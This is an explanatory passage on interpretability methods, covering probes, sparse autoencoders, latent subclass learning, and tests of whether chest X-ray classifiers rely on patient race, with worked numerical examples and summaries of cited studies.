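A simple input can make a category easy to predict and, for the same reason, unnecessary for the network to work out. Brodjian and colleagues show this with three variants of Othello. The first replaces the sandwiching rule for placing discs with a simpler one that allows a move next to any of the player's own discs. The second keeps the sandwiching rule but never changes a disc's colour after it is placed. The third makes both changes.

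The researchers used a linear probe to predict each square's state from the activations. They scored it by the fraction of error it removed compared with always guessing the square's most common state, where 1 is perfect. They also edited the activations to change one disc, then scored the predicted moves from −1 (matching the original board) to +1 (matching the changed board).

| Game | Probe on the list of moves | Probe on the trained network | Result of changing the activations |
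|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 |
| Simpler placement | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Simpler placement, no colour changes | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no colour changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 |

In the last game, probes read the board most accurately, but intervening on what they read works least well. Discs never change colour in this game, so every playthrough fills the board with the same checkerboard, and a disc's colour depends only on its square. A probe can therefore be perfect even on an untrained network, and representing colour separately would not help the trained network.

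A failed change doesn't always mean that the network makes no use of the category. In the third game, legal moves still depend on colour. The probe's direction worked poorly for changing the board there, although it was good for reading it. Brodjian and colleagues succeeded, with a score of +0.86, when they instead trained a small network to produce suitable activations for a given board at one particular move.

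Small networks trained on ordinary Othello can also encode information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer network plays legal moves about 95% of the time and encodes the board linearly, but doesn't use that encoding to choose its moves, while a four-layer network does.

### Probes that pick up something else as well

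A probe can also predict its target accurately while partly measuring something else. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates this with two scores, T and T + 0.5N, where T is 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, and N is 1 for men and 0 for women.

| Person | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 1 | 1.5 |
| Female surgeon | 1 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 0 | 0.5 |
| Female nurse | 0 | 0 |

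Both scores rank every surgeon above every nurse, so both have an AUROC of 1, and testing accuracy on surgeons and nurses cannot distinguish them. But changing a nurse from a woman to a man moves the second score halfway to that of a female surgeon, while the first score stays the same. Gender is a nuisance attribute here, a property distinct from the target but correlated with it in the data.

Klein trained 70 linear probes to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', using activations from seven depths of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. In the training data, 90% of surgeons were men and 90% of nurses were women, close to the natural proportions in the collection of biographies. Another model then swapped only the pronouns, other gendered words and first names in test biographies. Two judge models accepted 93% of the 1,561 edits as changing gender without changing the occupation.

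The best probe had an AUROC of 0.998, and 65 of the probes were statistically equivalent to it. Among those 65, changing a person's gender in the text moved the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the average difference between surgeons and nurses. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect, so editing alone doesn't explain the shifts.

The problem can also arise with an attribute that has no natural connection to the target. In ordinary product reviews, words like "I" and "my" are about equally common in negative reviews (66%) and positive ones (68%). Klein selected training reviews in which these words accompanied negative opinions 90% of the time. Adding or removing a first-person reference then changed the sentiment scores of equally accurate probes by 11% to 22% of the difference in score between positive and negative reviews. For a second language model, Gemma-2-9B, the range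 was 6% to 25%.

Words like "not" and "never" are associated with negative reviews in ordinary writing, yet the probes relied on them less than on first-person references. Under the same 90% correlation, the typical shift was 5% to 6% for these words and 12% to 17% for first-person references. When Klein removed the correlation from the training data, most of the consistent shift disappeared for gender and both kinds of wording. Most of the reliance therefore came from the probes' training data rather than the natural association.

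An assessor can reduce the problem without editing any texts. Klein chose the probe that did best on female surgeons and male nurses, instead of the one with the best overall score. This reduced the effect of gender from 22% to 13% and lowered AUROC by only 0.001. When the candidates also included probes trained after removing the gender directions from the activations, the effect fell to 3%. Both remedies require the assessor to name and label the nuisance attribute, so the effect of an attribute nobody thought of would remain.

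Because these edits change the text rather than the activations, they show what the probe's score responds to but not whether the language model itself relies on gender.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

Researchers sometimes skip the fitting in step 4 and calculate a direction by subtraction. They give a model prompts that present a task as a test and prompts that present it as ordinary use, and take the difference between the average activations for the two sets. They then measure how well this direction separates new texts of the two kinds. Some researchers treat the result as a measure of how well the model recognises tests, and check whether it rises with model size.

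Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, checked how much the results depend on the wording. He wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of describing ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around the same tasks. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, one pair gave a correlation of +0.94 between model size and score. Changing only the description of ordinary use gave correlations of −0.02 and −0.82. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 were negative. Depending on the wording, a researcher could have concluded that larger models are better or worse at recognising tests.

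Correlations based on four models can be noisy, but these patterns were fairly stable when Noël split the scoring texts in half. The directions themselves also differed between pairs of wordings, with an average similarity of 0.37, where 1 means the same direction. Two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995.

More test texts wouldn't solve this. Noël put the reliability of comparing models with one pair of wordings at 0.018, where 1 is perfect. Unlimited texts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. An assessor comparing models this way should therefore put effort into writing more prompts, and report the result for each.

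### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe doesn't show that the network lacks the information. The network encoded the whole board, but the linear probe for black and white did poorly because its labels didn't suit that encoding. A probe may also fail because the texts contain too little information about the category. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who probes the same language model for gender on three sets of texts. On pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the AUC is 1.0. On realistic texts, about seven in ten of which don't mention gender, it is 0.70. On 100 texts with even fewer mentions, it is 0.55, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

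Simple counting explains much of the drop. Suppose a share α of the texts mentions gender, and the probe reads every mention perfectly. The AUC is the chance of ranking two texts correctly when one comes from each group. If at least one of them mentions gender, the probe gets the order right, and if neither does, it has to guess. The best possible AUC is therefore

1 − (1 − α)² / 2.

With α = 0.3 this is 0.755, and with α = 0.1 it is 0.595. Hai and Li's longer formula, for mentions that the probe can't read perfectly, always gives a lower figure.

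They also estimate the smallest share of informative texts that an audit could reliably detect:

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n).

Here n is the number of texts, and s is the distance between the two groups' activations, measured in standard deviations. z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the auditor is willing to raise a false alarm or miss a real effect. For 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.64 and 0.84, so the numerator is about 5.1. If s is 1, about half the texts must mention gender in an audit of 100, but only about 5% in an audit of 10,000. If the share is lower than required, Hai and Li recommend reporting the audit as "underpowered", not the model as "unbiased".

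### What a probe result supports

Suppose an assessor probes the tumour network for MSI and gets an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out tumours. Before reporting that the network encodes MSI, the assessor should run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and train a simple classifier on obvious features of the slides, such as their colours. The assessor should also score the probe separately on the 120 tumours where BRAF status and MSI disagree, because BRAF mutation is a nuisance attribute here.

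If the probe passes these checks, the assessor can report that, on slides like these, the activations encode information about MSI beyond what the simpler sources provide. The result doesn't show that the network uses MSI to produce its BRAF score, or that MSI is the exact category encoded. A probe for "many immune cells among the tumour cells" might do just as well. An assessor who suspects this should label that category too and compare the two probes on slides where the categories differ.

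Now suppose the assessor looks only at tumours without MSI and probes for BRAF mutation. There are 39 mutated tumours and 429 others, and the probe gets an AUROC of 0.55. According to the formula that Hai and Li use, a worthless probe's score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√[(39 + 429 + 1) / (12 × 39 × 429)] = 0.048.

A result of 0.55 is therefore unremarkable. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect only if the true AUROC were about 0.62 or higher. The assessor can report that this probe, at this layer and with these labels, found no clear sign of the mutation, but this evidence falls well short of showing that the network doesn't encode it.

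The assessor can strengthen the negative result by trying other layers, a non-linear probe and related labels, such as the particular type of BRAF mutation. They can also use equally few examples to probe for something the activations are known to encode. If a probe for MSI still works with only 39 positive tumours, the small sample alone is less likely to explain the BRAF probe's failure, although a fainter trace of the mutation could still go unnoticed.

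## Finding categories without supplying the labels

A probe can only find categories that the assessor thought to label. An assessor can instead look for groups in the activations first, then work out what the members of each group have in common. This can turn up categories that nobody would have thought to label, though the assessor's choices still affect which groups appear.

### Clustering

A clustering program puts inputs together when their activations are close. The assessor has to decide how many groups to ask for and what "close" means. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and four slides produce these values:

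| Slide | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 2 |
| R | 8 | 4 |
| S | 4 | 8 |

Two different groupings correctly describe the same eight numbers. If the program looks for two groups using straight-line distance, it puts P with Q and R with S, which separates weak activations from strong ones. If it uses cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of the activations, it puts P with R and Q with S, because the first activation is twice the second in one pair and half of it in the other.

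Clusters also tend to follow whatever varies most. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) note in *Asking without Telling* that in language models this is often the word itself or its sense. Someone who wants to know how a model groups people and places might get a cluster for each common word instead. Principal component analysis, an older method, has a similar weakness because it finds the directions along which activations vary most. As Barez and colleagues point out, these directions must also be at right angles, so they poorly fit categories that overlap, as MSI and BRAF mutation do.

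### Latent subclass learning

Michael and his co-authors wanted to steer the search towards a topic without supplying the categories. Their method, latent subclass learning, trains a probe to classify inputs as "yes" or "no" using a set of unnamed subclasses. For example, the question might be whether a phrase names a particular thing, such as a person, place or date. The training labels are only "yes" and "no", so any division of the "yes" phrases into people, places and dates has to come from the activations.

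The steps are:

1. Collect a language model's activations for phrases that name something and for an equal number of phrases that don't, where possible.
2. Give the probe N subclasses, each with its own row of weights Wᵢ. The researchers used N = 32.
3. For a phrase with activations x, compute a score Wᵢx for each subclass, and combine the scores into one probability of "yes".
4. Adjust the weights until the yes/no answers are as accurate as possible.
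5. Put each "yes" phrase in the subclass with its highest score, and look at what ended up together.

The formula in step 3 is

P(yes) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(Wᵢx)) = Σᵢ exp(Wᵢx) / (1 + Σᵢ exp(Wᵢx)),

where σ is the sigmoid. One high score is enough for a "yes", and it doesn't matter which subclass it belongs to. With three subclasses and scores of 3, 0 and −2, the sum is 20.1 + 1 + 0.1 = 21.2, so the probability of "yes" is 21.2 / 22.2, or about 95%. The first subclass accounts for 20.1 / 21.2, or 95%, of that sum, so the phrase goes there.

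Nothing so far stops the probe from putting every "yes" phrase in one subclass. The researchers therefore added two terms to the quantity that training minimises. Both use entropy,

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is 0 when one subclass has all the probability and log N when all N have equal shares. If p(x) is the division of one phrase among the subclasses, and p̄ is the average division over a batch of phrases, the terms are

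batch-level term = log N − H(p̄)

instance-level term = average of H(p(x)).

The batch-level term is high when most phrases fall in a few subclasses. The instance-level term is high when single phrases are divided among several. With only two subclasses, the extreme cases are:

| How the phrases are divided | Batch-level term | Instance-level term |
|---|---|---|
| Every phrase entirely in subclass 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
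| Every phrase half in each | 0 | 0.69 |
| Half the phrases entirely in 1, the other half entirely in 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last division keeps both terms at zero. The same thing happened on real data when the researchers tried each term separately on BERT. The "effective number" in this table counts subclasses by how evenly they are filled, so a nearly empty subclass adds almost nothing.

| Terms included | Effective number of subclasses | Subclasses a typical phrase is divided among | Accuracy on the yes/no question |
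|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.85 | 1.45 | 96% |
| Batch-level only | 4.78 | 31.23 | 96% |
| Instance-level only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 93% |
| Both | 7.00 | 1.10 | 88% |

With both terms, the probe found about seven clear groups, compared with an effective number of 9.7 in the dataset's official labels, but it was less accurate on the yes/no question.

Michael and colleagues then compared the groups from BERT and ELMo, another language model of that period, with the official labels. A score of 1 would mean that one group contained every phrase with a given label and nothing else.

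| Official label | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |

ELMo's activations separated people from everything else quite cleanly, while BERT's grouped people with nationalities and places such as countries. The official labels distinguish "three" from "third", but the groups from both models put numbers up to about seven with words like "third", and larger numbers elsewhere. An ordinary probe for the official labels would have missed this grouping.

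When the probe finds a familiar category, that is good evidence that the category is present in the activations, since nobody supplied it. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is absent. When the researchers supplied the official labels, a standard probe on BERT scored 0.87 overall, compared with 0.48 for the unnamed subclasses, so this method misses a good deal of what the activations contain. BERT also splits rare words, including many names, into pieces, which may be why people didn't form a group of their own.

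The official labels also had some influence, because the researchers chose the strength of the two terms by checking which settings agreed best with those labels on two of their tasks. An assessor without labels would need another way to choose the strength, perhaps repeating the training and keeping settings that give similar groups each time.

### Sparse autoencoders

Latent subclass learning still needs a yes/no question, but a sparse autoencoder needs only activations, often from hundreds of millions of tokens. It is a second network that learns a long list of features and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Each feature has a direction in activation space and, for a given input, a strength that sets how much of that direction to add.

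If x is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Dz + b.

A, a, D and b are learned numbers. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, z contains the strengths of the features, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z),

where the first part is the reconstruction error and S(z) is a penalty that grows as more features are active, often just the sum of their strengths. The assessor chooses λ. In a common variant called TopK, the assessor instead chooses a number k, and the autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features for each token. The assessor also chooses the length of the list.

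A new feature is identified only by a number. To name it, researchers collect passages in which it is active and ask a person, or more often another language model, what the passages have in common. They can then score the description by how well a model can use it to tell which new passages activate the feature.

### Two lists for the same activations

A good reconstruction doesn't determine which features belong on the list. For example, suppose a network processes red or blue squares and circles, and a layer has two activations. One list has separate features for colour and shape, with the directions red (1, 0), blue (−1, 0), square (0, 1) and circle (0, −1). Another list has a feature for each combination of colour and shape.

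| Object | Activations | Using separate features | Using combined features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | red + square | "red square" |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | red + circle | "red circle" |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | blue + square | "blue square" |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | blue + circle | "blue circle" |

Both lists have four features and reconstruct all four objects perfectly, so only the sparsity rule can distinguish them. If S(z) is the sum of the strengths, it equals 1 + 1 = 2 for each object with the separate features. With the combined features it equals √2, or about 1.41, because one feature has to cover the diagonal distance from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The combined list is therefore better by this measure, and also under TopK with k = 1. With k = 2 the lists tie, and which one the autoencoder learns may depend on the random numbers at the start of training.

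A combined list, with entries such as "red square", and a separate list, with entries such as "red" and "square", fit the activations equally well. An assessor who got the combined list might therefore report a category of red squares that the network may not have. If later layers respond to red the same way whatever the shape, the separate list describes the network better, but the reconstruction error doesn't measure how later layers respond.

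### Longer lists

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the same effect with three colours and three shapes. A short list can cover them with six features, while a longer one may have nine, one for each combination. They tested whether something similar happens in GPT-2, a small language model, by training autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features on the same layer.

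Researchers moved features from longer lists into shorter ones. Some features improved the reconstruction because they added information the shorter list lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the shorter list already covered. Of the 1,536 features on the second-shortest list, 657 had no close counterpart on the shortest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Other features were narrower versions of a feature on the shorter list, or mixtures of several.

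Leask and colleagues then trained another sparse autoencoder on the feature directions to see whether features could be broken down. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. But the parts reproduced only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so the Einstein feature may contain more than these parts.

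A longer list can also leave gaps in a general feature. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that fails to respond to "short" because a separate feature responds to that word instead, so anyone searching with the general feature would miss it. An assessor can detect such gaps by training an ordinary probe for "starts with S" and looking for words to which the probe responds strongly and the feature doesn't.

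### Repeating the training

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting numbers between training runs. They paired the features from two runs to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared only if it scored at least 0.7 for similarity to its partner (1 is identical) both in what activates it and in the direction it adds. Only 30% of about 131,000 features from part of Llama 3 8B were shared, compared with 42% of about 33,000 from a much smaller model, Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

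Some of the unshared features made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on new passages. Its closest available match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. An assessor who trained only one autoencoder could find this category and describe it accurately without knowing that a second run would have missed it.

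These results show that one run does not give a complete list of the model's own categories, but they leave open what the unshared features are. In their reply, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these features are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Similarly, we need two axes to locate a point on a flat sheet of paper, but we can turn the axes by any angle and still describe every point. Two people can therefore choose different axes and describe the same sheet.

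One test used artificial data with 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time. A feature found in the plane in one run reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, although the runs found similar regions.

They then trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than the 30% for Llama, but these autoencoders had fewer features and the rule for a match was looser, since it compared only the directions that features add. Features that almost never reappeared tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions. The main directions that these unstable features covered in one run also accounted well for the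 unstable features in other runs.

The reply makes the instability less worrying, but single features still aren't reliable units. The unstable features covered an effective 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, so the shared region takes up much of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

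The choice of sparsity rule had a large effect on their results:

| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Variation reproduced | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

Within TopK, allowing more active features improved the reconstruction of the activations but made the list less repeatable. This fits the example with the coloured shapes, where a looser limit produced a tie. An assessor who wants categories that others can reproduce may therefore do better to allow fewer active features and accept a slightly worse reconstruction.

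### Categories spread over several features

Some categories don't correspond to a single feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied properties that vary gradually, such as temperature, colour and the year. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a property lie along a curve or surface. The autoencoders covered it with many overlapping features, each active on one stretch. When the property was the year, many autoencoders had some features that responded to the decade and others that responded to a particular last digit, and so became active every ten years. Someone who looked at only one last-digit feature would struggle to guess that it helps to represent time.

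Different runs can divide the same curve at different places, which is another reason features change between runs. To find the whole curve, the assessor has to group the features again, which means choosing another measure of similarity. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on features for days, colours and temperature. Comparing the features' directions did not group features of the same property together. Measures based on which features are active together worked best, including one that also accounts for features that tend not to be active together, as those for Monday and Thursday might. The test was small, with only three features for each property.

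The same grouping method found a set of features that the researchers hadn't been looking for. The set seemed to track how much measurement error or imprecision a scientific passage described. They called it "epistemic uncertainty", a reasonable name, but one that covers much more than measurement error.

### Checking a name

Names often come from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and those passages may share several properties. Suppose a feature in the model that sorts a shop's messages is most active on complaints about late parcels, and the assessor names it "delivery complaint". A rival name is "mentions a parcel". The assessor can test both on 200 new messages, chosen so that the names make different predictions:

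| Messages | Number | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery complaints with the word "parcel" | 50 | 47 |
| Delivery complaints without it | 50 | 4 |
| Thank-you notes with the word "parcel" | 50 | 45 |
| Thank-you notes without it | 50 | 1 |

"Delivery complaint" predicts the feature correctly for 47 + 4 + 5 + 49 = 105 messages, or about 53%, which is close to chance. "Mentions a parcel" predicts it correctly for 47 + 46 + 45 + 49 = 187, or about 94%. If the assessor had tested only complaints about parcels and thank-you notes that didn't mention parcels, both names would have scored 96%.

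A name can pass its test even if the feature it describes is unimportant. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and some descriptions of the resulting features still scored well. But hardly any of those features reappeared when the researchers repeated the training. An assessor should therefore check both whether the name predicts the feature and whether the feature reappears when the training is repeated.

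### Categories without a human name

A group may have no good name in any human language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for such cases. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single activation found by OpenAI researchers in 2017 that matched the sentiment of film reviews fairly well. Because of that name, people could easily assume that it also agreed with human judgements of sentiment in other cases. With a new word, they would remember that they still had to check this.

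One objection to coining new words is that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues agree but reply that long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine. They also point to earlier work in which researchers extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, so people can learn categories that are new to them. For an assessor, though, a long description that someone else can test is probably more useful than a short word that nobody can apply. Referring to a feature by its number already avoids misleading associations, so a new word is an improvement only once people can use it.

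One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. In one experiment, the model Gemma scored its own answers to many questions. The researchers then trained a new word on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, so that it would stand for whatever Gemma scored as good. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this new word, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, modestly higher than the 3.2 for "extremely not". The experiment shows that a word can represent a pattern in a model's scores. It doesn't show that the method can discover a group in the model's activations, because the training examples defined the category.

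In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a newer Gemma model what its new words meant and tested the answers. In their test, called plug-in evaluation, they replaced the new word in a request with the model's description of it and checked whether the same behaviour followed. In this table, 0% is the model's ordinary behaviour and 100% is behaviour that matches the examples used to train the word.

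| Behaviour that the word was trained on | New word | Long description | First synonym offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% ("unmatched") |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% ("solitary") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% ("small") |
| Average over seven behaviours | 92% | 83% | 25% |

In the test, "solitary" proved to be a wrong name for frequent use of "like". The mistake probably came from the training method, because the researchers had started the word they were training from the numbers for "single". The long descriptions did much better, but another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated them from Gemma's answers to a dozen questions. For "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini's description was based on how often the word appeared in those answers, rather than on a description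 of the habit in them.

A name can also pass the test even if people wouldn't understand it. When asked for synonyms of its word for one-sentence answers, Gemma included "lack". Requests for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of Gemini's from 37 to 4. Few people would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one. Assessors who plan to put a name in a report should also give it to someone who hasn't seen the examples, and check whether that person can use it to sort new ones.

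## Testing whether outputs depend on an encoded category

Probes, clusters and sparse autoencoders can show that a network encodes a category, but showing that its outputs depend on that category requires a different kind of test. For example, researchers have studied for several years whether networks that detect disease in chest X-rays also rely on the patient's race.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. For X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists generally believe the task is almost impossible. The obvious explanations don't account for this, since body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build together gave 0.65. The information is also spread across the image, as a ninth of it was usually almost as good as the whole.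 *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work by Burns and colleagues in which a count of the pixels in each shade of grey was enough to identify race.

These networks learned to identify race because the researchers trained them to. A network trained to detect disease receives the same images, so it could use race as a clue, but it might not.

### Reading race from a disease network

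Gichoya and colleagues also took a network trained to detect disease, froze all but its last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. This amounts to a linear probe on the layer before the output. The new layer could predict race, and they concluded that such networks are at risk of using race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that training a new last layer to predict race from a network's activations can't show that the network uses race in its diagnoses. Suppose a layer has two activations, x₁ and x₂, and the network diagnoses a disease from x₁ + x₂. A new last layer might predict race perfectly from x₁ − x₂, but changing x₁ − x₂ while keeping x₁ + x₂ the same would never change the diagnosis.

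They repeated the test on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and added comparison networks that could not have learned about race. Each figure is the AUC for telling one group from the other two.

| What the network had learned before the test | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
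| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network had never processed an X-ray, but its features predicted race about as well as the disease network's did. The disease network's result therefore isn't evidence that learning to detect disease involved learning race. It isn't evidence of the opposite either, because a network could rely on general-purpose features that happen to encode race.

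Glocker and colleagues then trained a network on disease, sex and race together. It detected disease about as well as the disease network, but its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher on average. So the disease network encoded race much less strongly than it could have, and adding race labels to the training didn't improve disease detection. This is evidence against the disease network relying heavily on race, but a weakly encoded category can still affect an output if the last layer gives it enough weight.

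Glocker and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the disease network's activations. Along the main direction of variation, the activations differed clearly by disease but hardly by race, with only one of three comparisons between racial groups reaching statistical significance. However, the network's final scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) differed between Black patients and both other groups. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they warn that this kind of inspection can miss weak links. It also ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, not by how much those directions affect the diagnosis. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* applies the same inspection to a general-purpose X-ray network and finds larger differences by sex and race than in a network trained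 on CheXpert.

### Comparing error rates

A network's errors often differ between racial groups. This might be because the network uses race, but the groups in a test set usually differ in other ways too. In CheXpert, for example, the Black patients were several years younger on average and had pleural effusion less often.

Glocker and colleagues dealt with this by resampling patients from the test set, some more than once, so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and in rates of each disease. The table shows false positive rates before and after resampling. For the label "no finding", a false positive is a patient who has a disease but whom the network reports as clear.

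| Label and dataset | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| "No finding", CheXpert | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.20 |
| "No finding", MIMIC-CXR | 0.19 → 0.20 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.18 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 0.22 → 0.22 | 0.15 → 0.16 |

Most of the gap for "no finding" seems to have come from who was in the test set, but much of the gap for pleural effusion remained after resampling. Neither result settles whether the network used race. Resampling can only balance recorded properties, so the remaining gap could come from differences in disease severity or from labelling errors that were more common in one group. Equal error rates could also hide two effects of race that cancel out.

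Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, made a similar comparison with 117 chest X-ray classifiers. When they pooled two hospitals, the racial groups with the most and fewest false positives typically differed by 21 per 100 X-rays without the disease. The typical difference was 12 within one hospital and 6 within the other, so much of the pooled gap came from differences between the hospitals. The false positive gap was significant in 107 of the classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. It was still significant in 88 when hospital, age band and X-ray angle were held fixed.

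By contrast, none of the 117 classifiers had an AUROC that differed significantly between races at either hospital. The classifiers seem to rank patients about equally well within each group but give some groups higher scores overall, so a single cut-off produces more false alarms for those groups. Small differences in AUROC could have been missed, since at one hospital the difference for a typical classifier had to be about 0.08 to count as significant. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when they built classifiers on a network with random weights, so an assessor can't treat a gap in false alarms as evidence that a network has learned to recognise race.

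Assessors can also compare several networks that encode race to different degrees. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures whether unfairness in a network's results rises and falls with how strongly the network encodes an attribute. A close relationship would be better evidence that a network uses the attribute than a gap between groups in one network's results, although whatever strengthened the encoding may also have changed other things.

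### Changing the image

A more direct test would change a patient's race in the X-ray, leave everything else alone, and see whether the diagnosis changes. Nobody can take such an X-ray, so *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator to produce one. The generator is meant to remove anything that predicts race from its internal code for an image. It then rebuilds the image with a chosen race. A statistical test compares a classifier's outputs for the different versions.

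On artificial data, where the correct answer was known, the test flagged 96% of the classifiers that depended on the attribute and 22% of those that hardly did. On two collections of real X-rays, the figures were about 96% and 15%. The X-ray results are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had to use the same generator as the test to grade how much each classifier depended on race. If the generator changes more than race, both the test and the grading go wrong.

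A separate network recognised the intended race in 89% to 94% of the generated images. This shows that the generator changed the images enough, but it may also have changed features it should have left alone. It is also hard to define which features those are. If two groups of patients differ in build, someone has to decide whether changing the race in an image should also change the build, and the answer to "does the classifier use race?" may depend on that decision.

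### Removing a category from the activations

An assessor with access to the network can change its activations instead of the image. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced a method called amnesic probing, which tries to make a network forget a category:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the category from the activations.
2. Remove the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction.
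3. Repeat with new probes until none of them does better than guessing.
4. Check how much worse the network now does its original task.

Assessors who use this method treat a drop in performance as evidence that the network was using the category. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows why that can be wrong. Its example is a classifier that predicts people's jobs and ignores gender. Suppose the classifier has two activations but uses only the first, which is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses. The second is 2 for men and −2 for women.

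A gender probe should use only the second activation. But if most surgeons in the data are men, the probe may also give some weight to the first. Suppose its weights are 0.6 and 0.8. It still gets everyone's gender right, so its accuracy gives no warning. If w is the list of weights and z the activations, removal gives

z′ = z − (w · z)w.

For a male surgeon, w · z = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so the new activations are 1 − 2.2 × 0.6 = −0.32 and 2 − 2.2 × 0.8 = 0.24.

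| Person | Before removal | After removal | Job classifier's answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 1, 2 | −0.32, 0.24 | nurse |
| Female surgeon | 1, −2 | 1.6, −1.2 | surgeon |
| Male nurse | −1, 2 | −1.6, 1.2 | nurse |
| Female nurse | −1, −2 | 0.32, −0.24 | surgeon |

If 90% of the surgeons are men and 90% of the nurses are women, the classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 10%. An assessor using amnesic probing would conclude that the classifier had relied heavily on gender, when it had not used gender at all until the removal.

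The removal also took out too little. The second activation is still positive for every man and negative for every woman, so a new probe could predict gender perfectly. Removing that probe's direction as well would leave both activations at zero for everyone, erasing all information about both gender and job.

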